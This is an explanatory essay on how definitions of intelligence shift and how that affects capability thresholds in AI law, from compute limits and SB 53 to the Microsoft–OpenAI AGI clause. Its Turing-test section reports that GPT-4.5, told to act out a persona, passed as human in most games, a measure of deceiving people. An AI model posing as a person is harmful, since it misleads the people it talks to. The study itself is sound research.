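# How shifting definitions of intelligence affect capability thresholds in AI regulation

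## How AI rules decide which systems they cover

Most rules written for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply to only a small number of AI systems. A spam filter and a model that can help design a virus are both AI, and a government that treated them alike would regulate the first too heavily or the second too lightly. Rule-makers therefore usually set a threshold at which duties begin. The threshold might be a certain amount of computing used in training, a dangerous ability, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability.

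The requirements for crossing a capability threshold can change. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. For decades this mattered mainly to arguments about the word "intelligence", but it matters more now that laws depend on similar words. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most powerful models. The European Union has its own law, and leading developers have written safety policies that tie precautions to what their models can do. When the meaning of one of these thresholds changes, some companies gain or lose obligations.

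### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common outside AI. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, and US banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve.

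Suppose a town has had several deadly crashes, and its council decides to require a special licence for driving a fast car. The council cannot test every car on a track, so it defines a fast car as one whose engine produces more than 200 horsepower. The concern is road deaths. Engine power is the proxy, something measurable that stands in for the concern. The value is 200 horsepower, and the duty is to get the licence.

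Most of the difficulty comes from the mismatch between the concern and the proxy. Legal theorists call a rule overinclusive when it catches harmless cases and underinclusive when it misses harmful ones. A rule that requires a licence above 200 horsepower is both, because it covers a careful driver with 300 horsepower who may endanger nobody and misses a drunk one with 90. Such a rule can still be worth having. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal proxies fail, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Any cut-off is also arbitrary, because danger rises gradually and barely differs between 199 and 201 horsepower.

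California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has the same four parts (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from the AGORA archive of AI laws). The concern is catastrophic risk, which the legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The proxy is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and the value is 10^26. A developer above that value must publish a report with each new model. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The legislature relied on a correlation between the number of operations and catastrophic risk, since the number has no direct connection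 with weapons or deaths.

### Training compute and the other kinds of line

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts the numbers inside it until its output improves. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of steps. People write these totals as powers of ten because they are so large. For example, 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, which is ten times the 10^25 that the EU uses in its AI Act.

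FLOP and FLOPS are easily confused. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOP to measure the total calculation in a training run and FLOPS, where the final "S" stands for "per second", to measure the speed of the hardware. A computing cluster that sustained 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days.

Compute thresholds select AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that models grow more capable as developers train them with more data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers) and more compute, so a threshold can pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and data centre operators may be able to check it. However, compute is a proxy for capability, which is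 itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that rules built on nested proxies are especially prone to drift away from their purpose. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter.

A capability threshold removes one of those layers because it depends on what the model can do, such as whether it could substitute for scarce weapons expertise. This is much closer to what people fear, but much harder to measure. Nobody can test a model until it exists, so the threshold also does little to govern how a developer trains it.

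Other rules are based on characteristics of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of the usual measures of size. They note that a headcount rule could miss companies like DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm with a very influential model, while covering big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by applying its revenue test only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. Legislators can also count users, as the EU does for online platforms with at least 45 million a month, but user counts are available only after release.

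Other rules rely on named concepts, of which AGI is the best known. Experts disagree about how to define AGI, how to measure it and whether anyone can build it. A rule that takes effect "when AGI arrives" has no numerical threshold, so somebody has to judge whether it has arrived, and the choice of judge may matter more than the definition. "Frontier model" falls between these concepts and numerical thresholds. It roughly means a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current ability, but each law that uses the term defines it separately, generally by compute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer a relative definition that covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

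### Law, contract and company policy

The legal force of a definition depends on the kind of document it appears in. A statute binds everyone it covers, and SB 53 carries civil penalties. Statutes are slow to change unless the legislature has authorized another body to amend them. The EU allows the European Commission to amend the compute figure in its AI Act without new legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53, in a yearly report to the legislature that is first due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals on frontier AI before the US Congress in early December, but these are bills and do not bind anyone yet.

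A contract binds only the parties that signed it. They can renegotiate a definition between themselves, and outsiders may never see the text.

Voluntary company policies are the easiest rules to change because the company that wrote them can usually rewrite them. In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that each developer voluntarily adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model captures the patterns in text after the first stage of training. The developer would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for the rival developer Anthropic with interest and some reservations. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models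 learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have quite different abilities.

These categories overlap. SB 53 requires a large developer to define its own capability thresholds and comply with the framework that contains them, which gives legal force to a document that began as a voluntary promise. The developer may still revise the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues note that developers who sign and comply gain a presumption that they conform to the AI Act.

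### How a line moves

Here, "redefinition" means any change to a rule's wording, test, number or interpretation that alters which systems count as having crossed a capability threshold.

Lawmakers could change what a rule covers by changing its wording. If a rule about cars with big engines is changed to say "passenger car" instead of "car", it no longer covers vans with big engines. Nevada's legislature had to make a similar change after passing the first US law on driverless cars in 2011. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the law defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature soon repealed the law and enacted a more detailed definition.

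A change of test is less visible. Engineers can measure power at the engine or at the wheels, where the reading is lower because the gearbox and axles absorb some of the power. If a council moved the measurement to the wheels, many drivers would no longer need the licence, even though the figure of 200 stayed the same.

Or it could change the number, to 300 or to 150. US controls on exporting supercomputers show how much a threshold can change. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the figure six times between 1994 and 2000, including three times in 2000, to 85,000 million, more than 430 times the original. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that beat most supercomputers, so the figure meant little. In 2006 the government also replaced the unit of measurement.

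Interpretation can also change what a rule covers without any change to its text, and an agency and a court may interpret the same term differently. In 2010, the US Department of Energy decided that the "small electric motors" in a federal statute included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites the case in discussing AI and explains that the Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference, so a US agency that stretches or narrows a statutory term without clear authority is now more likely to lose in court.

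The effect of the council's rule could change even if the council did nothing. Carmakers might learn to build light cars that reach dangerous speeds on 180 horsepower, while ordinary family cars come to exceed 200. The rule would then miss some of the fast cars it was meant to cover and burden many family cars. Something similar happened with a 1992 law in which Congress put royalties on digital music recorders. Its definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives, which seemed unimportant at the time. When an early MP3 player copied its music from a hard drive, a court held that the law did not apply, and remarked that its ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

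Something like this may be happening to compute thresholds. They count the computation used in training, but developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation during inference, when the finished model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it compared attaches any obligation to inference. A relative definition such as "within a year of the best" is less exposed to this, but its scope can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If progress slowed, very few systems would remain in scope.

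### Correction or lost protection

Any of these changes can loosen a rule or tighten it. The supercomputer controls loosened, while US controls on AI chips tightened. After the first version of the chip controls in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified its best products to fall just outside the limits and sold them in China, and a year later the Commerce Department rewrote the rule to cover the modified chips. Sometimes the direction depends on whether a rule joins its conditions with "or" or "and". An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that exceeded a compute threshold *or* could be expected to perform as well as models that did, so it would have covered more models as training became more efficient. The final draft covered models that exceeded the threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so its coverage would have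 narrowed as computing became cheaper. The cost condition excluded no models at first, because any model over the threshold already cost more than that.

Who gains from a change is weak evidence about whether it was justified. American computer makers gained each time officials raised the supercomputer limit, which could be called goalpost-moving, but keeping the old limit would have protected very little because comparable machines were increasingly on sale from makers outside the United States. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a contrasting case. It banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. The missile complied with the treaty's wording, but the danger of a nuclear strike from space remained, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban that covered such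 missiles until 1979.

In the first case, the line had stopped tracking the concern behind it, while in the second the concern was as strong as ever but a weapon fell outside the rule's wording. A change in what an AI threshold covers raises the same question of whether it corrects the rule or removes a protection that its drafters meant to apply, usually with less evidence available to answer it.

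## How AI milestones were reclassified after machines reached them

People argued about whether changes to the standard for machine intelligence were corrections or excuses long before any law depended on the answer. It is partly true that experts said chess required intelligence, then decided it never had once a computer won. But this common account often combines statements from different people. If one philosopher says in 1970 that chess requires thought and another says in 1997 that it does not, they disagree, but neither has changed their mind. Better evidence comes from the few people who stated their views publicly both before and after a machine succeeded.

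### Chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. If a program ever did, he thought, it would be generally intelligent and as moody as a person, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this had seemed far-fetched to him even at the time.

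In January 1988, someone asked the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", according to Scientific American (1990). Ten months later a program called Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California.

In February 1996 Kasparov played six games against Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could evaluate 100 million positions a second. He lost the first game but won the match 4–2. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that the first game had given him his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence". The computer had pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it, with no forced way of winning the material back, a move he had thought no computer would make.

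Hofstadter drew the opposite lesson from the same match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told a New York Times reporter, whose article The Spokesman-Review carried as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He said that Kasparov thinks deeply but a machine can play well without doing so, just as it is possible to fly without flapping one's wings. A decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him that the game was less lofty than music or literature. He had therefore already given up his 1979 view while the human champion was still winning.

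Two other people in that article barely changed their standards. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade. He was wrong about the date and admitted that he had not expected brute calculation to play such a large part. But he still said Deep Blue was thinking, because it discarded useless lines of play instead of examining every one. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes a passage from a year earlier in which Simon wrote that computers had been thinking for 35 years. The philosopher John Searle replied "Baloney". He thought a chess victory mattered no more than a pocket calculator's ability to add, because in his view human intelligence requires consciousness.

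A law of the time that imposed duties on "machines that think" would have covered computers from about 1960 if Simon had been the judge. Searle would not have applied it to Deep Blue or any stronger chess program, because in his view no chess move could show that the machine was conscious.

In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, called the margin narrow, though the second game shocked even the machine's developers. Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, had told his students the year before that computers would need many more years. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted the mistake but argued that Deep Blue was unintelligent because its abilities were so narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. He concluded that it was "a little bit" intelligent.

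Later comments were more dismissive. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an extract from a 2013 profile, quotes Hofstadter as saying "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", because its victory explained nothing about how people play. Kasparov had seen a glimpse of intelligence in the machine when he played it. Years later, in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that computer superiority had always been "just a matter of time" and compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

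### Go

In 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be now that computers had come so close at chess. He suggested the board game Go, or perhaps filling in a tax form without getting audited. Go has so many possible moves that searching ahead as Deep Blue did gives poor results. In July 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at the game. George Johnson, who wrote the article, thought such a victory would be a sign that AI was starting to match natural intelligence.

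In March 2016, about 19 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself.

Lee had expected to win comfortably. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, he said he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities until one of its moves changed his mind, and that it was surely creative. His reaction resembles Kasparov's in 1996 and contradicts the idea that people always think less of a machine when it wins. Hofstadter's views on the two games were also more mixed than his remark about chess suggests. In October 1997, a year and a half after he decided that chess needed no thought, he organized public symposia on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. Stanford University's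 *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* lists chess and Go among the areas he found most interesting, where programs had produced "amazingly human-like results".

People who discounted AlphaGo because it could only play Go were using a standard almost two decades older than the program. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) dates the term AGI to 1997 and describes how the idea required ability across many fields, so that winning at one game was no longer enough. McDermott also made breadth his standard that year.

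### The Turing test

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game (Turing, 1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking without being contradicted.

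He was less hopeful in a 1952 radio discussion. Whenever a machine turns out to have an ability people thought was theirs, he said, they look at how it works, decide the method is rather base, and conclude "I wouldn't call it thinking". He was describing what is now called the AI effect, before the field of AI had a name.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game as a controlled experiment, published as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The interrogators, who were students and paid online participants, each held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then had to say which was the person. A random guesser would pick the program half the time. The interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, so they were right in only 27%, far below the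 70% maximum Turing had predicted.

That score came from GPT-4.5 after Jones and Bergen had told it to act like a shy young internet user who writes slang. Without those instructions, it scored 36%. They also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, and it scored 23%. GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored 21% without persona instructions.

Scientific American's 2025 article calls the Turing test the primary benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950 and says that GPT-4.5's success "barely made the news". This quiet reception is weak evidence that people had changed their standard for intelligence, because hundreds of millions of them had already chatted with such programs by 2025 and may not have been surprised that one could pass for a person.

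Many critics of the Turing test also objected to it long before any machine could pass it. In the early 1950s, the philosopher Wolfe Mays objected in *Can Machines Think* to Turing's replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. He meant his objection to hold even if people could not tell a machine from a human. Mark Halpern criticized the test's premises in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis in 2006. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, he wrote that computers keep performing feats that look like thinking, while critics like him keep denying that it is thinking, because a computer can do anything that people know how to instruct it to do.

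### Research mathematics

Mathematics lost some of its standing as a sign of machine intelligence decades ago. Early AI researchers wanted programs that could factor polynomials and do calculus with symbols. They succeeded so well that the work stopped counting as AI and became part of the study of algorithms, as Garson O'Toole recounts in *Quote* (2024). In 1996 a computer at Argonne National Laboratory proved a new theorem. The next year McDermott mentioned the proof, along with chess, as the result of many small improvements rather than a breakthrough. Machines still seemed a long way from doing original research at the level of the best mathematicians.

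The results of late 2026 are at that level. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many other results had rested on this assumption about the difficulty of a basic logic problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the computer-checked proof and the simpler ones that researchers posted within days. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

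The people closest to this work have not played down the result. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave its speed in mathematics as a major reason.

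Mathematicians were worried even before these proofs. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that about 70% of the graduate students and postdocs who answered thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen within a couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6. Their worry does not depend on whether proving theorems takes intelligence, because they could lose their jobs to a machine that does it even if mathematicians later decided that the work had always been mechanical.

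The reactions to the mathematics are only weeks old, so it is hard to say whether people will discount it later. Kasparov made his "first glimpse" remark right after a game, and his alarm clock comparison years later.

### Who described the pattern

Several writers have observed that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, and books often credit the wrong one. O'Toole, who traces the origins of quotations, found a version from 1971. In it, the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited his colleague Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems that people do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Raphael was describing a field of research, not claiming that anyone had changed their mind about intelligence.

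Hofstadter's 1979 book credits Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early graphical interfaces, with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected this in *CV*, writing that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970. The date rests on his own recollection, and the earliest attribution of this wording that O'Toole lists is by Kasparov in 2017. Tesler's version is the bolder claim, because researchers can stop calling a problem "AI" simply because it has been solved, without anyone changing their idea of intelligence.

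The AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979 that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" said that it was not thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Wired in 2002 that once researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it "just a computation".

The best-known version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who named the field. O'Toole found three popular books on AI that credit him with it, all relying on a 2012 article. The earliest source O'Toole could find is an October 2011 obituary, *John McCarthy*, in which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer says he heard McCarthy describe the phenomenon. McCarthy may well have said it, but he was no longer alive to confirm the wording. Similar jokes, such as the anonymous "If it's useful,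 it isn't AI" from 1982, had by then been going around for almost thirty years.

McCarthy himself also discounted chess programs, complaining in 1997 that they had substituted computing power for thought. A Russian mathematician had called chess the fruit fly of AI, a simple subject that lets scientists learn about bigger ones. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

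### Why a feat stops counting

The simplest explanation, suggested by McCarthy's complaint, is that the task was a poor proxy for intelligence and people found that out. Bailey argues in *Reframing the "AI Effect"* that people expected good chess to require general intelligence because human players draw on many abilities to play it. Deep Blue showed that one narrow ability was enough. Davis pointed out that the machine could not answer "What is checkmate?" On this account, Hofstadter learned that good chess does not require general intelligence.

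People may have chosen poor proxies for intelligence because they judged difficulty by their own effort. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Seeing feels effortless compared with chess, but it relies on abilities that evolved over many millions of years.

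This explanation predicts that people will discount narrow machines and be slower to discount general ones. It fits chess well. It also fits the little commentary there is on the 2026 proofs, since the models behind them can also write software and hold a conversation. It explains less well why some critics still deny any intelligence to such models. Meyer (2026), in *Yes AI is intelligent prove me wrong*, complains that critics simply declare that they understand and that machines do not. He writes that they might be right, but that he sees no evidence for it.

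Brooks's remark suggests instead that people stop seeing intelligence in a machine once they understand how it works. Turing had similarly written in 1948 that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". McDermott thought this reasoning was mistaken, because if science ever explains intelligence, it will do so with small steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of single neurons. He imagined a grandmaster whose skill came from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past. People would call this insight because the right position would "just occur" to the player, but they would call the same process blind search in a computer, which would have to go through the list in plain view.

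McDermott's argument shows that knowing how a machine works is a bad reason to deny that it is intelligent, but people may still be swayed by that knowledge. This would not fully explain why people discount machines, because critics dismiss large language models as mere predictors of text even though nobody can fully trace how these models reach an answer. Perhaps a rough idea of the method is enough to make people stop seeing a machine as intelligent.

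Raphael's and McCarthy's sayings fit a third account, in which other fields absorb whatever works. Garbage collection, which automatically recovers memory a program no longer needs, was considered advanced AI when McCarthy developed it around 1960. It is now, as Meyer put it, an algorithm that keeps smartphones from freezing. This account explains much about how labels change, but little about Hofstadter's point, which concerned thought. Whether the "AI" label is dropped also depends on how attractive it is. Researchers avoided it when the field was in disrepute, whereas companies now apply it widely. Bender (2026), a linguist and critic of the industry, says that grouping chess programs, translation software and chatbots under one name is part of the marketing pitch. O'Toole himself suspects that the habit of dropping the label may be obsolete.

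Tesler himself attributed the reclassification to pride. In his view, many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. McCorduck, in a later essay, blamed a generation of Western intellectuals who took their identity mainly from being intelligent. Coverage of the 1996 match gives this some support. Science Musings (1996) reported relief among commentators that Kasparov had won, and an underlying fear that human minds and Deep Blue were more alike than people cared to admit.

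Hofstadter said in 1996 that he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. He therefore had a reason to want chess to be mechanical, but that does not make his argument wrong, and a machine with no general intelligence had nearly beaten the world champion. Quotations rarely show whether a motive or the evidence changed a person's mind. Controlled experiments on human distinctiveness are better suited to finding out.

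These explanations cover different parts of the record. The poor-proxy account has the strongest support in the chess case, because anyone could check what else Deep Blue could do. Absorption explains why the label disappeared. Familiar mechanisms and wounded pride probably contributed too, but the evidence for them is mostly people describing other people's motives.

### Did the hype move instead?

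Critics of AI reply that their standards stayed the same, while the field's promoters kept promising general intelligence and delivering something smaller. They can cite many examples. American Heritage (2001) reports that Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. Simon promised machines that could do any human work by 1985. McCarthy accepted a bet in 1968 that a computer would beat the chess master David Levy within ten years, and lost. *Artificial Intelligence* (1998) says that such exaggeration made the field's advocates "hostage to critics".

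The reply defends Searle well, since he never thought that chess showed anything. It also partly explains the muted reaction to Deep Blue. If promoters had presented chess as a step towards general intelligence, people could fairly ask what further steps had followed, and for years there were few. According to a historical article in Communications of the ACM, programmers mastered chess with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks, and IBM later lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, its quiz-show champion.

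The point about AI's promoters does not apply to Hofstadter, who was not one of them. He had expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at a high level, but one did so without it. Simon and McCarthy, who were promoters, correctly expected a computer to win at chess but were badly wrong about when. A forecast that comes true thirty years late was too optimistic, but the delay is a poor reason to say that the event was never going to happen.

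### How to tell a correction from an exclusion

Someone who says a machine's feat "wasn't really intelligence" may have learned something or may be protecting a conclusion. *Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, distinguishes the two using an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe also adjusted their theory to fit awkward observations, by adding small circles to the planets' orbits, but these additions predicted nothing new. By the same test, a revised definition of intelligence is legitimate if it explains what the machine's feat lacked and specifies what would count next, and illegitimate if it only explains away the last result. The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles meet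 this standard with each new version.

An objection published before the machine succeeded cannot be an excuse made up afterwards. Later objections may still be right, but they should have consequences that other people can check.

If chess does not need general intelligence, a machine could become the best player in the world and remain useless at nearly everything else. Deep Blue did, so the revised view of chess was correct on the main point. Had a 1979 law imposed duties on any program able to beat the world champion, it would have covered Deep Blue in 1997 even though the machine posed no danger, and lawmakers would have been right to change it.

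Hofstadter also named his next standard in advance, saying in 1996 that music and literature were different. He seems to have taken that standard seriously. In a 2023 interview, after language models had begun to write fluently, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, rather than claiming that writing had never required thought.

Davis's treatment of the same prediction is weaker. He wrote in 1996 that events had "thoroughly disproved" it, but also that the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weakness. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame that ability within chess, which one did the following year. Abstraction may be as important as he thought, but chess cannot support a claim that he would have kept whether Kasparov won or lost.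 Kasparov's alarm clock comparison has a similar weakness. It was well known in 1996 that Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, so its method gave him no new reason to take back what he had said about its play.

The Turing test is harder to judge because Turing offered it only as a sufficient condition for thinking. A machine that failed might still be thinking, so the low scores of GPT-4o and of GPT-4.5 without its persona do not refute him. The scores also show that the result depends heavily on manner, since GPT-4.5 passed when instructed to act like a shy young person and failed without those instructions. The five-minute version is therefore a poor measure of general ability, and a regulator who used it as a threshold could find the same model on either side of the line depending on its instructions. The test is a good measure of whether a program can deceive people into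 taking it for a person, however intelligent the program is.

Mays and Halpern easily pass the test of dates, but they name no performance that would change their minds. A regulator could therefore never use their standard, or Searle's, to establish that a machine had crossed a threshold. People who accepted Turing's test before 2025 and reject it now have more to explain. They might reasonably object that five minutes is too short and that ordinary interrogators are too easy to fool, although Turing used five minutes and an average interrogator in his own forecast. They could ask for an hour of questioning by experts instead. This change would be a correction to the test if they agreed before the next trial to accept its result.

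## What happens when "AGI" or "superintelligence" is used as a legal trigger

People who disagree about a test can still sign a contract that binds them to accept its result. Microsoft and OpenAI tried something like this with AGI. For years, Microsoft stood to lose rights under their agreement if OpenAI reached AGI, but the companies kept changing how that would be determined. In April 2026 they replaced the condition with dates.

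### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) quotes both the charter and this statement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft could sell products based on OpenAI's early systems, but it would have no claim on a system that met the charter's definition of AGI.

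CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a statement by OpenAI that its board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences excluded any such system. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding that its own product was AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do this too early (Fortune, 2025).

The charter's definition would have been little help in a dispute. "Most economically valuable work" might mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. It might include plumbing and nursing, or only what a person can do at a computer. Fortune paraphrased the definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". That version excludes physical work such as plumbing, and a system that only equals people would meet it, whereas the charter requires the system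 to outperform them.

The companies later adopted a financial test in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on in December 2024. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder instead understood the report to mean that the profit requirement was added to the charter's comparison with human workers.

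Profits are measurable, but they are a poor proxy for intelligence because they also depend on prices, competitors and the cost of chips. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre assistant with a billion subscribers. The test makes more sense as protection for investors, because it kept a declaration of AGI from cutting Microsoft off before OpenAI could pay Microsoft in full. That was a distant prospect in 2024, when OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test still required judgment, since "ability to generate" is a prediction about future earnings.

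Microsoft (2025) announced new terms with OpenAI on October 28. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. This improved on the old arrangement, although the announcement did not name the panel's members or the standard they would apply. The new terms also reduced the consequences of the panel's decision. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies set well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

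In February 2026, the two companies said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that did not use it.

| Right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider |
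| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The April announcement describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded from this phrase that the AGI condition was gone.

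Dates are much easier to enforce than an AGI trigger. Suppose Microsoft sued for a payment due in June 2029. The April terms end at a fixed date, the end of 2030, which neither company can bring forward with an announcement. A court would need only to check the date, the agreed percentage and the total paid so far. Under the October terms, OpenAI might reply that the panel had verified AGI in May. Microsoft might then argue that the panel had applied the wrong standard, or that the system had needed too much human help to count as highly autonomous. The court would have to hear conflicting expert testimony about a confidential model.

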